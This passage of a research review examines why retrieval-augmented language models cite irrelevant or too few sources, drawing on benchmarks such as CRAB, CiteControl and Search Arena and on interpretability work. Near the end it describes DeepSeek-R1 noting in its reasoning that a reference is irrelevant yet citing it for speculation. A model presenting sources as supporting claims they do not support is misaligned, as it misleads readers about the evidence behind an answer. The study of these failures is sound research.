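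This suggests that a passage about the right person misleads models more than one about someone else. But the passages about Erving also put a plausible wrong city next to his name, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the name. The models are from 2024 or earlier. Both this experiment and the one by Tan and colleagues scored answers without checking citations, so they show that models confuse entities but not how often models cite the wrong document as a result.

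### How partial matches get past the search step

These references can cause an error only if the search step retrieves them. Fayyaz and colleagues tested dense retrievers on pairs of documents that named the same entity, which is the situation behind entity overlap errors. For a question about the sister city of Leonessa, an Italian town, the two documents differed only in their first sentence. Both sentences named Leonessa, but one also named its sister city, while the other described where in Italy the town lies.

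The best retrievers, two versions of a model called Dragon, tended to score the document with the answer above the one without it. The original version of another retriever, Contriever, tended to prefer the document without the answer. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this poor result to its training, which didn't include examples of questions paired with relevant passages. When they broke the similarity scores down word by word, the words that matched the question's entity contributed more to the scores than the answer did.

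Retrieval systems also return passages about the wrong entity. An early measurement comes from *DuReader_retrieval* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022), a collection of real questions put to the Chinese search engine Baidu. The researchers picked 100 questions for which their best system had returned no passage labeled relevant in its top five, and examined all 500 passages by hand. In 53.4 percent of these wrong results, an important phrase in the question (an entity, number or modifier) didn't match the passage. Their main results don't give a separate figure for entities.

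This study examined failures, so it doesn't show that half of all search results are about the wrong thing. About 15 percent of the supposed mistakes were relevant passages with incorrect labels. Search systems have improved since 2022, but they still rank by similarity, and partial matches can score very high. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the passages that linked Erving to Baltimore scored about as high for similarity as the top Wikipedia results.

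### Tracing a citation inside a model

In the examples above, models cite references with matching names, but the match may not have caused the citation. Van Dort and Heuss looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024.

They asked the model short factual questions, each one twice, with a single document each time. In one run the document contained the answer, for example "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" for the question "What is the capital of Uganda?" In the other run the document was irrelevant, which they call a distractor. They prompted the model to cite the document if it used information from it, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

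D is the model's score for an opening bracket minus its score for a full stop, measured at the end of the answer. A high D means the model is about to cite.

To find the parts of the model that determine D, they used a method called activation patching. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between words, and another component, the MLP, processes the information at each word separately. The intermediate results are called activations. The researchers copied selected activations from one run into the other and measured how D changed:

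score = (D_patched − D_distractor) / (D_relevant − D_distractor)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose D is 3 with the relevant document and −5 with the distractor. If copying one activation into the distractor run raises D to −1, the score is (−1 + 5) / (3 + 5), or 0.5, meaning that this change restored half of the tendency to cite. The researchers also copied activations from the distractor run into the relevant one to see which were necessary for the citation.

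The process begins with the entity, in the early layers. In the first layer, the MLP adds information to the word "Uganda" in the document, and the model passes this on to the word "Uganda" in the question. Swapping the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the activation marks Uganda as something the document also mentions.

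In the middle layers, between 10 and 20, many components each contribute a little. Copying one component's output from the relevant run typically restored 10 to 30 percent of the tendency to cite. Disrupting one could have a much larger effect. Replacing the output of a single attention head in layer 15 with its output from the distractor run removed more than 60 percent of the tendency. The researchers suggest that these layers carry out a series of checks, and that failing any one of them is enough to prevent a citation. This is only a hypothesis, because patching shows which components matter but not how they are connected.

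In the late layers, the signals combine at the end of the answer. Components there, including an attention head in layer 24, raise the score of the bracket relative to the full stop. This measure can't distinguish a component that promotes citing from one that only keeps the sentence from ending.

The researchers then tested whether they could control citations by strengthening or weakening the components they had found. Multiplying the components' outputs by 1.2 restored more than 90 percent of missing citations. Multiplying the outputs of a smaller group by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 spurious citations but made the answers slightly less accurate. With only 13 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, from about 42 to 87 percent.

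This isn't yet a useful fix. On the full set of questions, strengthening the components produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones, and weakening them reduced both. The components seem to affect how readily the model cites more than whether it cites the right documents. On questions that require several documents, strengthening them increased the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1 to 2.4 percent, so the model still failed almost every time.

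Van Dort and Heuss also argue, more broadly, that the model may decide whether to cite by a process that runs alongside answering and doesn't depend on it, since the activation at the answer was not among the most decisive. The evidence is thin because they did not trace how the model produces its answer, so they can't tell how much the two processes have in common.

### What the distractors leave untested

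How far these results explain entity overlap errors depends on the distractors. Van Dort and Heuss picked them at random from factual sentences with the same type of relation and names of similar length. For the Uganda question, a distractor would be something like "Lima is the capital of Peru," which keeps the relation but changes the entity.

The table shows the possible combinations, with invented sentences in every row but the first.

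| Document, for "What is the capital of Uganda?" | Names Uganda | Names a capital | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala is the capital of Uganda | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the relevant document |
| Lima is the capital of Peru | No | Yes | Yes, as the distractor |
| Uganda shares a border with Kenya | Yes | No | No |
| Peru shares a border with Chile | No | No | No |

The document about Uganda's border is the equivalent of the Salmonella page, and the experiment would include such a document only by accident. The relevant document always contained both the entity and the answer, while the distractor normally contained neither, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the entity from the effect of the answer. The model would cite the sentence about the border if a matching name is enough, but not if the checks in the middle layers also require the answer.

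The signal at the word "Uganda" makes the first possibility plausible but doesn't establish it. "Uganda" is the last word of the document in the example, so the information that reaches the question from it could also reflect earlier words, including "capital". The signal might then mean that the document gives Uganda's capital, which would be a much better reason to cite it.

The 13 spurious citations don't fill this gap either. They occurred with distractors, which were presumably about other entities, so a matching name can't easily explain them. The shared relation might explain them, which would make them more like wrong-entity errors. Citations can also follow the wording of the answer. In experiments by Wallat and colleagues, planting a few words from the answer in a different document often moved the citation there.

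The study therefore gives good evidence that a recurring entity contributes to citations in one small model, under simple conditions with a single document. It doesn't test whether a recurring entity is enough on its own to cause a citation, as the usual explanation of the Salmonella error assumes. Running the same questions with sentences like the one about Uganda's border would test this directly.

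### CRAB's entity statistics

Zhong and colleagues looked for signs of entity confusion in a different way, by counting the biomedical terms in the answers of seven models to CRAB's English questions. They used two programs that recognise such terms to collect the entities in the question (Q), in the references (R) and in the answer (A), and calculated four percentages:

entity precision = |A ∩ R| / |A|

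entity recall = |A ∩ R| / |R|

Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ R| / |A ∪ R|

query entity coverage = |A ∩ Q| / |A|

Entity precision is the share of the answer's entities that also appear in the references, and entity recall is the share of the references' entities that appear in the answer. Jaccard similarity combines the two. Query entity coverage is the share of the answer's entities that come from the question, although the paper's wording leaves the denominator somewhat unclear.

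They use these figures to explain why Claude-3.7-sonnet scored worst of the seven models on CRAB. In their view, its high overlap with the references shows that it repeats their content without judging its relevance, and its low query entity coverage shows that irrelevant content distracts it. The table lists these figures beside the CRAB results, using raw counts recovered from the published percentages. "DeepSeek" and "Qwen-2.5" in the entity analysis are assumed to be DeepSeek-V3 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

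| Model | Entity precision (%) | Entity recall (%) | Query entity coverage (%) | Irrelevant references cited (of 300) | Curation Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 32.6 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 56 | 71.9 |
| o3-mini | 20.9 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 103 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23.7 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 95 | 70.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28.6 | 6.0 | 9.3 | 103 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.7 | 7.5 | 16.5 | 142 | 67.2 |
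| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 114 | 64.8 |
| Claude-3.7-sonnet | 31.2 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 172 | 60.6 |

The other models' results contradict this explanation. Zhong and colleagues write that Claude is significantly higher than the rest on all three overlap measures, but Gemini-1.5-pro has higher entity precision. Gemini also cited the fewest irrelevant references of the seven models and had the best overall score. If high entity precision were a sign of poor judgement, Gemini should have done badly. Query entity coverage has the same problem, since GPT-4o's is lower than Claude's, yet GPT-4o scored ten points higher on the benchmark.

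Claude has the highest entity recall and Jaccard similarity, but these results are not independent evidence. A model's Jaccard similarity equals 1 / (1/P + 1/E − 1), where P is its entity precision and E is its entity recall, and the published values fit this formula for all seven models.

The figures also don't follow the benchmark scores in general. The correlation between entity recall and Curation Efficiency is −0.43 across the seven models, but +0.11 without Claude. The apparent link between copying more from the references and worse curation therefore comes from the one model it is supposed to explain. For query entity coverage, the correlation across all seven models is close to zero.

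A more basic problem is that R mixes entities from relevant and irrelevant references. A model would have high entity precision whether it stayed close to the relevant references and ignored the rest or copied from all of them. This may be why Gemini and Claude look so similar on these measures even though Claude made almost twice as many citations (345 against 176).

Low query entity coverage is equally ambiguous. A question about drugs for lymphoma may contain only one biomedical entity, while a thorough answer names several drugs and their targets. Each correct drug the model adds lowers coverage.

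The low entity precision values are also odd. Taken literally, they mean that at least two-thirds of the entities in every model's answers appeared nowhere in the references, which is hard to believe of answers based on those references. The programs may have counted different names for the same thing, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", as different entities. Zhong and colleagues don't discuss this.

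CRAB's published questions and labelled references could support a better test. Someone could divide the irrelevant references into those that contain the question's key entity and those that don't, then compare how often a model cites each kind. A much higher rate for references that contain the entity would be evidence that a shared entity makes the model more likely to cite a reference, while similar rates would suggest that the model cites whatever it receives.

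## Accepting every source: when the answer becomes a list of the documents

In an accept-all error, a model cites every reference it receives and summarises the prompt instead of answering the question. Each sentence may describe its reference accurately, so a reader can't find the error by checking citations one at a time.

Zhong and colleagues saw the error mostly with questions that ask for a list, such as "clinical studies of a certain drug", likely in part because these questions set no limit on the answer. A model can always add another item to a list, whether or not it fits with the others, but a reference about something else has no obvious place in an explanation of why the pathogen of brucellosis is a bacterium. The references also arrive as a numbered list, often with one study or drug each, so a model that copies this structure produces something that looks like the requested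 answer.

But the model doesn't always make this error on list questions. In the bispecific antibody example, it cited the irrelevant record of JY-207b and two other references but left out references 2 and 3, so it was selecting among the references. Zhong and colleagues also don't report how often the error occurred with each type of question, so the link to list questions rests on their impression from reading the answers.

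### The heaviest citers in CRAB

Five of the 26 models that CRAB tested in English cited at least 60 percent of the irrelevant references. The table shows their counts, again calculated from the published percentages, along with two models that were more selective, for comparison. The row for Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B corrects the swapped columns in the paper's appendix. The last two columns, explained below, cover answers that cite all five references, which was possible for 97 of the 100 questions.

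| English questions | Relevant cited (of 194) | Irrelevant cited (of 300) | All five cited, if decisions are independent | All five cited, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B | 171 | 236 | 37 | 10 to 78 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B | 180 | 202 | 25 | 0 to 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 172 | 192 | 20 | 0 to 64 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 171 | 189 | 19 | 0 to 63 |
| Claude-3.5-sonnet | 177 | 180 | 17 | 0 to 60 |
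| GPT-5 | 164 | 138 | 7 | 0 to 46 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 120 | 56 | under 1 | 0 to 18 |

Even the models that cited the most references cited relevant ones at a higher rate than irrelevant ones. Claude-3.5-sonnet cited 91 percent of the relevant references and 60 percent of the irrelevant ones, while a model that always accepted every source would have cited 100 percent of both. If these models make the accept-all error, they make it only in some answers.

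The totals don't show how many answers cited all five references. Claude-3.5-sonnet's 180 irrelevant citations could come from 60 answers that cited all three irrelevant references and 40 that cited none, or from 80 answers that cited two and 20 that cited one. In the second case, no answer cited all five. The last column gives the fewest and the most answers that could have cited all five, given each model's totals.

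The smaller Tulu model is the only one that must have cited every reference in some answers. To reach 236 irrelevant citations in 100 answers, it had to cite all three irrelevant references in at least 36 of them. Three of those 36 could be answers to questions with no relevant references, and another 23 could have left out a relevant one. That leaves at least 10 answers that cited all five references.

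The manual sorting of errors doesn't narrow these ranges, because none of the five heaviest citers was among the six models it covered.

### Testing for a habit

A simple calculation shows what to expect from a model that considers each reference separately. Its chance of citing all five is then the product of five separate chances. For Claude-3.5-sonnet, this is

(177/194)² × (180/300)³ ≈ 0.912² × 0.6³ ≈ 0.18

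or about 17 of the 97 questions. Chance would typically move this number up or down by about 4. If the model had in fact cited all five references in 45 answers, separate decisions with these odds would be a poor explanation. It would look more like a model that sometimes selects and sometimes accepts everything. The CRAB paper doesn't report how many answers cited all five, so nobody can run the test on the published figures.

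A high share of answers citing all five references wouldn't prove that the model habitually accepts every source either, because some questions come with more confusing references than others. Suppose Claude-3.5-sonnet cited 90 percent of the irrelevant references for half of the questions and 30 percent for the other half. The average would still be 60 percent, but the expected share of answers citing all five would rise from 18 to about 31 percent, even if the model had no such habit.

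A result of exactly 18 percent would not prove that the decisions were independent, either. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 761,495 citations by commercial search systems. They checked for three faults: the answer distorted the source, the source was an unsuitable type for the subject, or the source's purpose clashed with the user's. If the faults were independent, 0.42 percent of citations should have had all three. Seo and colleagues found exactly that percentage and conclude that the faults occur independently. But their other percentages imply that about 6.6 percent of citations had both of the first two faults, while independence predicts 8.3 percent. Some faults coincided less often than expected and others more often, and these differences cancelled out in the percentage of citations with all three.

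A better test would add a clearly irrelevant reference, such as a bus timetable for a question about metformin. A model that accepts everything would cite it, while one that only misjudges difficult references would leave it out. The order of the citations could provide a second clue. CRAB shuffles its references, so their numbers are unrelated to relevance. If a model cited five references in random order, they would run from 1 to 5 once in 120 answers on average. Seeing that order often would suggest that the model was going through the references in sequence, although it could do so while still judging each one.

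There is some evidence of a similar problem outside biomedicine. In *GaRAGe*, Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had professional annotators label about 35,000 passages for 2,366 questions. They conclude that models "tend to over-summarise". They measured the share of answers in which the supplied passages support every factual sentence. When only relevant passages counted as support, that share fell from 68 to 52 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 81 to 68 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and from 63 to 56 percent for GPT-4o.

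These gaps suggest that many answers contained at least one sentence taken from an irrelevant passage. They don't show that a model used every passage, because one such sentence is enough to fail the stricter test. Sorodoc and colleagues also compared each model's citations with those in an answer written by an annotator, and the best F1 score was 58.9 percent. A model's score also falls when it cites a relevant passage that the annotator didn't cite.

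The clearest sign of the models' poor selection comes from 427 questions for which the passages didn't contain enough information. The models should have declined to answer these, but even the best one did so only 31 percent of the time.

### Instructions and training

The simplest possible cause is the model's instructions. Khan and Bhuyan's rule that every sentence must end with a citation, for example, requires a model to attach a reference even to background sentences. The CRAB paper doesn't include the prompt for its main test, so it is unclear how strongly the wording encouraged models to cite.

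Models also cite heavily when their instructions don't mention citing, at least in commercial products that their developers have already set up to cite. Seo and colleagues sent 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten search-augmented models. Their prompt specified no format, number or preferred type of source. The 112,000 answers contained 1.27 million citations, or about 11 each, and only 7 percent had none. This count includes repeated citations of the same page and doesn't show how many retrieved pages the models left out.

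The effect of training is easier to see because CRAB includes three large models with a common origin. Meta trained a base model on a large body of text, then trained it to follow instructions, which produced Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Nvidia trained the Instruct model further on human judgements of helpfulness to make Nemotron. The Allen Institute for AI made Tulu 3 by applying its own further training to Meta's base model. The table shows how many irrelevant references each model cited.

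| Irrelevant references cited (of 300) | English | French | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 119 | 69 | 84 | 78 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 189 | 164 | 160 | 187 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B | 202 | 164 | 160 | 143 |

The three models are the same size and learned from the same initial text, so the difference most likely comes from later training. Nvidia's extra training was associated with 59 percent more irrelevant citations in English and more than twice as many in French and Chinese. Nemotron also cited more relevant references, 171 compared with 154 in English, so it became less selective in general. The comparison can't show which feature of the training was responsible. The training could have taught the model to write more complete answers, to write longer ones, or to cite more because people like citations.

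Answers may also include extra information by design. According to *GroUSE* (2024), a benchmark for software that grades document-based answers, it is common to include related information that doesn't directly answer the question, to avoid frustrating users and keep them engaged. One of its reference answers does this. A model trained on such answers could learn to include anything on the topic.

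Training a model on well-cited answers doesn't prevent unnecessary citations either. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on existing question sets, then tested it on about 70,000 combinations of questions and documents. Of the 40,985 answers with errors, 12,656 contained redundant citations, which they call overcitation. They then trained other models to prefer good answers to faulty ones like these. Those models scored higher than earlier methods on a combined measure of citation precision and recall in 24 of 27 comparisons.

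Song and colleagues measure overcitation by comparing each citation with the sentence it is attached to. An answer could therefore accept every source and still have no redundant citations, if it gave each irrelevant reference its own accurate sentence. They also report that changing the prompt was an unreliable remedy because it made models refuse too often or answer too readily.

### Do people reward extra citations?

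Many developers train models on human ratings, so a model could learn to cite more sources just because raters prefer answers with more citations. The best evidence for this preference comes from Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*. For seven weeks in spring 2025, they ran a public website where users asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and could vote for the better one. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 models.

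To find out which features went with winning, they used a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests. With an added feature such as the number of citations, it can be written as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βx))

where s_A and s_B are the overall strengths of the two models, x is the normalised difference in citations, and β measures how strongly citations go with winning. They found a β of 0.209. For two equally strong models, a lead of one unit on this scale would raise the chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent.

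Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether this advantage depended on the citations supporting the claims. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to label each cited page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it, or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a β of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. Users apparently gave almost as much credit for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones.

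"Irrelevant" here means irrelevant to the claim, not to the user's question. An accept-all answer usually describes its references correctly, so most of its citations would count as supporting, and supporting citations had the slightly larger advantage. The study doesn't measure how users react to a well-supported sentence that doesn't answer their question.

The results are also correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Users also preferred longer answers (β = 0.334), and a longer answer has room for more citations, so the two preferences are hard to separate. The link between citations and votes was strongest for requests for analysis and wasn't significant for requests for practical guidance.

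On Search Arena, reasoning models cited fewer sources than comparable models without reasoning, yet they were among the three models with the highest win rates, all above 60 percent. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models filter out irrelevant pages before answering. In CRAB, however, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cited 192 irrelevant references in English, while the related model DeepSeek-V3 cited 114.

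In *CLAPNQ* (2024), a benchmark of long answers based on passages, annotators tended to prefer concise answers. GPT-3.5 and Mistral often wrote much longer answers than the reference, with extra irrelevant information, and annotators often marked these as less appropriate. Users in Search Arena preferred longer answers, but less than half as strongly when they wanted a single fact, so the type of question may partly explain the conflict between the two results.

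Together, these studies make it plausible that ratings encourage extra citations, especially for broad questions. None trained a model on such ratings and then measured whether it cited more irrelevant references. Nemotron comes closest, but Nvidia's training changed much more than the model's citations.

### Models that cite too little

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) found in *Citation Failure in LLMs* that models often fail to cite documents the reader needs, which would be rare if models had a general habit of citing everything. They built CiteControl, a benchmark that records which documents are necessary to verify each answer, and the revised paper tests 18 models on it, including GPT-5.2. Each prompt contains about 20 documents, and verifying the answer takes one or several of them, depending on the question.

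In one of their examples, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on March 28, 2004. If a model gives the right date but cites only the second document, the reader can't verify from the citation that Kinshasa is the capital.

Buchmann and Gurevych separate such cases from wrong answers, which no set of documents could support. Their main score is the share of necessary documents the model cited, calculated only on questions it answered correctly. If E documents are necessary, only the first E + 1 citations count, so citing all 20 documents in arbitrary order doesn't guarantee full marks.

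Every model with at least 3 billion parameters scored above 95 percent when one document was enough to answer the question, but all of them did worse when the answer depended on several. On MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four Wikipedia paragraphs, GPT-5.2 scored 87 percent and Llama-3.3-70B scored 49 percent.

When models left out necessary documents, they tended to cite too few overall rather than simply citing irrelevant ones instead. GPT-5.2 answered about 1,660 MuSiQue questions correctly but missed at least one necessary paragraph in 504 of them. In those 504 answers, it cited one paragraph too few on average, and 89 percent of the citations that counted towards the score were correct. All 18 models cited too few paragraphs in such cases on MuSiQue, and 17 did on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional news events.

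These averages cover only answers that failed to cite a necessary document, so they are biased toward too few citations. They exclude answers that cited every necessary document plus several irrelevant ones. But this bias hardly matters for some models, such as Llama-3.3-70B. It left out a necessary paragraph in 633 of its roughly 715 correct answers, and in those 633 it cited 1.3 paragraphs too few on average. Every prompt contained 16 to 18 irrelevant paragraphs, so the model clearly wasn't citing everything.

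### How the same model can make both errors

CRAB also tested Llama-3.3-70B, which cited 174 of the 194 relevant references in English and 142 of the 300 irrelevant ones. The same model cited too much on CRAB and too little on the other benchmark, so the tasks must explain much of the disagreement.

Part of the explanation is what each benchmark can detect. When a question has several necessary documents, a model has more chances to leave one out, and CiteControl's main score is designed to detect these omissions. The score doesn't penalise an extra citation unless it pushes a necessary one out of the first E + 1. CRAB penalises every irrelevant citation, and many of its irrelevant references are deliberately confusing. The number of irrelevant documents alone can't be the reason, since CiteControl's prompts contain far more of them.

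The instructions also differ. CiteControl requires a short answer with no explanation, and on MuSiQue it instructs the model to cite all the paragraphs needed to verify the answer. Its prompts include three worked examples. CRAB's questions are open-ended, so a model has room to write about any reference.

A third possibility is that models tend to cite the documents whose content appears in their answers. In the coup example, the answer takes the date from the second document and nothing from the first, so a model following this rule would cite too little. If someone asks for clinical studies of a drug and the model writes an item about each of five references, the same rule leads it to cite all five. The accept-all error would then begin when the model chooses what to write about, before it places any citations.

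Some results from CiteControl fit this explanation. On MuSiQue, 97 percent of the words in the correct answer also appear in the last necessary paragraph, compared with 7 to 12 percent for the earlier ones and 10 percent for the irrelevant ones. Models found the last paragraph much more often than the earlier ones. But a match in wording can't be essential, because most models still cited the right document nearly every time on a set of yes-or-no questions where the answer shares almost no words with the necessary document.

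### CiteNtion: adding citations the model missed

To recover missing citations, Buchmann and Gurevych developed CiteNtion, which scores every document using three signals and cites the highest-scoring ones. The first signal is the model's own citations, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each citation marker. The second is attention, the numbers inside a model that determine how much it draws on each earlier word as it processes a new one. The third is the document's similarity to the question and answer combined, as calculated by BM25 and the Dragon retriever.

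For an answer r, a document s and one attention head d, the attention score is

M_d(r, s) = (1/|r|) Σᵢ Σⱼ A_d(rᵢ, sⱼ)

where A_d(rᵢ, sⱼ) is the attention from word i of the answer to word j of the document, and |r| is the number of words in the answer (strictly, both are counts of tokens). CiteNtion averages this over many heads, either equally or with more weight on those that proved useful in training. A simple linear formula then combines the scores from the three sources. This requires training only a small number of weights, and the language model doesn't have to write anything more.

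The combination raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on MuSiQue from 49 to 79 percent, and Qwen3-32B's from 76 to 85. Buchmann and Gurevych also tried it on questions about scientific papers and on summaries of government reports. For these tasks, they measured the share of statements that the two highest-scoring passages supported. On average, that share rose from 45 to 80 percent for Llama, but only from 56 to 61 for Qwen.

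Some of the improvement may come from the number of citations rather than better choices. On CiteControl, the unaided model sets its own number of citations and often cites too few documents, while CiteNtion always selects one more than the question requires. It takes the required number from the benchmark's answer key, which an ordinary system doesn't have. CiteNtion also needs the model's attention values, which companies with closed models don't provide.

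In its tested form, CiteNtion can't correct an accept-all error. When a question has one necessary document, it cites two, so at least one citation is unnecessary. When no document is relevant, it would still cite the highest-scoring ones. To leave out irrelevant documents, it would need a minimum score for citation, which Buchmann and Gurevych didn't test.

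## Why models cite documents they can recognise as irrelevant

A model that cites an irrelevant reference may have misclassified it as relevant, or it may be able to identify the reference as irrelevant but cite it anyway. These faults need different remedies, since better medical knowledge could improve the model's judgement of relevance but wouldn't help if the model doesn't use that judgement when it writes.

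### Labelling and citing the same references

Zhong and colleagues tried to separate the two faults by giving ten models the same questions and references in two tasks. In the first, a model only labelled each reference as relevant or irrelevant to answering the question. In the second, it wrote an answer with citations, as in the main benchmark.

On average, the models did worse when they had to write than when they only had to label. With the paper's misprints corrected, their mean Irrelevance Suppression was 72.05 for labelling and 65.69 for citing. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.42 to 50.23, but Gemini-1.5-pro rose from 68.98 to 78.96.

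The paper reports only F1 scores for the labelling task, but the two scores for each model are enough to work out how many relevant and irrelevant references it labelled as relevant. DeepSeek-R1's scores, for example, fit a model that labelled 156 of the 194 relevant references and 91 of the 300 irrelevant ones as relevant. Whole-number counts reproduce the printed scores exactly for nine of the ten models, and GPT-5 is off by 0.03 on one score. The fit also implies that the labelling task used only the 100 English questions, not the 400 reported in the paper, so the two tasks can be compared directly.

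| English questions | Relevant, labelled relevant (of 194) | Relevant, cited (of 194) | Irrelevant, labelled relevant (of 300) | Irrelevant, cited (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 156 | 172 | 91 | 192 |
| QwQ | 167 | 167 | 129 | 169 |
| Doubao | 172 | 162 | 111 | 143 |
| Claude-3.7-sonnet | 163 | 173 | 149 | 172 |
| GPT-5 | 173 | 164 | 117 | 138 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 169 | 165 | 115 | 134 |
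| GPT-4o | 167 | 146 | 93 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 168 | 136 | 112 | 114 |
| o3-mini | 167 | 157 | 108 | 103 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 173 | 120 | 131 | 56 |
| Average | 168 | 156 | 116 | 132 |

Models seem to cite irrelevant references mostly because they misjudge them as relevant. The average model labelled 116 of the 300 irrelevant references as relevant, and cited 132. For GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, the two numbers are almost the same.

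DeepSeek-R1 is the clear exception, because it labelled the fewest irrelevant references as relevant (91) but cited the most irrelevant references when writing (192). At least 101 of those citations therefore went to references it had labelled as irrelevant. The same subtraction gives at least 40 for QwQ and 32 for Doubao. Across all ten models, at least 240 of the 1,316 citations to irrelevant references (18 percent) went to references that the citing model had labelled as irrelevant.

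The true share could be much higher, because a model may have cited different references from the ones it mislabelled. Comparing the two sets of answers reference by reference would show the true share, but the paper reports only totals. Some mismatches would also occur by chance, because a model can give a different label on a second try. Chance could easily explain GPT-4o's difference of 2, but not plausibly a difference of 101.

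Gemini-1.5-pro had the opposite pattern. Its answers left out at least 75 irrelevant and 53 relevant references that it had labelled as relevant. Of the references it labelled as relevant, 57 percent were relevant, compared with 68 percent of those it cited. Writing an answer therefore doesn't always make a model less selective, and may make it more selective if it cites only the references that fit best into its answer.

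Across the ten models, the correlation between the two tasks was 0.153 for relevant references, 0.176 for irrelevant ones and 0.308 overall. Zhong and colleagues interpret these low values as evidence of a gap between identifying relevant references and using that information.

Ten models are too few for that. The 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.176 runs from about −0.51 to 0.73, and leaving out DeepSeek-R1 alone raises the correlation to 0.52. A correlation also shows only whether models that label better also cite better. It could be perfect even if every model cited dozens of references it had labelled irrelevant.

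The model may also apply different standards in the two tasks. When labelling, it judges whether a reference is relevant "to answering the query". When writing an answer, it could still use a reference it had labelled irrelevant to support a background sentence.

Relevance labels may themselves depend on matching names. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) found that a small model that scores documents for relevance relied heavily on whether names in the question and document matched, though the analysis covered only nine examples.

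### Information that models have but don't use

Labels record only a model's output. *Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) looked inside 16 open models for signs that they can detect missing evidence. It used 2,391 questions and replaced the names in the documents with invented ones so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Each question had three versions, each with five documents. The documents contained the answer in one version, lacked it in another, and gave two contradictory answers in the third.

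The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the version from a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its accuracy ranged from 69 to 91 percent across models. When prompted to refuse or report a conflict where appropriate, most of the same models did little better than the 33 percent expected by chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, the classifier scored 91 percent and the best prompt scored 34 percent.

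This gap exaggerates how much information the models fail to use. The classifier was trained on about 5,000 labelled examples and can extract information that the model itself never uses. But Huq and colleagues report that altering the activations in the most informative layer changed the models' behaviour, so the information has some effect. Some of the smaller models also failed because they answered every question, regardless of their instructions.

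A larger model, OLMo-3.1-32B, made the opposite mistake. On average across four prompts, it responded correctly to 97 percent of the questions whose documents lacked the answer, but only 41 percent of those whose documents contained it. The only reasoning model in the study, gpt-oss-20b, matched the classifier's 82 percent with its best prompt.

The study tests whether a set of documents is sufficient as a whole, while citing requires a decision about each document. Still, it suggests that models can fail to act on information they have, and one possible reason is a strong tendency to answer. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) found that models shown only irrelevant text still gave false answers more than half the time, and that adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) argues that a system should therefore check the passages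 before the model writes anything.

A tendency to answer is a weaker explanation for the irrelevant citations in CRAB, where nearly all questions came with two relevant references. DeepSeek-R1 could have answered those questions without citing the irrelevant references.

### Doubts in the reasoning text

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out intermediate steps before their answer. Zhong and colleagues examined these steps to learn why models cite documents they can recognise as irrelevant, and they print shortened examples from three models.

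DeepSeek-R1 was asked how COVID-19 affects pregnant women and their babies. One irrelevant reference linked certain small RNA molecules from the heart to the severity of COVID-19 and deaths from it. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the reference "doesn't specify pregnant women". It then wrote that the damage to several organs described in the reference might relate to complications in pregnancy, and cited it. The final answer states that the reference doesn't explicitly address pregnancy, but that the same mechanisms may worsen the mother's health and indirectly affect the baby.

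This is the clearest published case of a model acknowledging that a reference is irrelevant and citing it anyway. The acknowledgement warns readers, but the model still attaches the citation to speculation about something the document never discusses.

QwQ-32B was asked why it is important to recycle used packaging from experimental drugs. The irrelevant reference described how people dispose of unused drugs, not their packaging. The model reasoned that improper disposal is common and that packaging might also end up in the trash unless people recycle it. It then cited the reference for a claim about the hazards of discarded packaging.

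Nothing in the printed excerpt suggests that QwQ detected the mismatch. It presented evidence about drugs as evidence about their packaging, so this is closer to a wrong-entity error. But Zhong and colleagues shortened the text and may have removed an expression of doubt.

The third case falls between these two. The question was how to identify specific genes in a DNA sequence, and the irrelevant reference described a statistical method for comparing genomes. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output wrote that the method could help classify organisms "without prior knowledge of specific genes". The model came close to acknowledging that the method doesn't answer the question, but still recommended it as a more advanced option.

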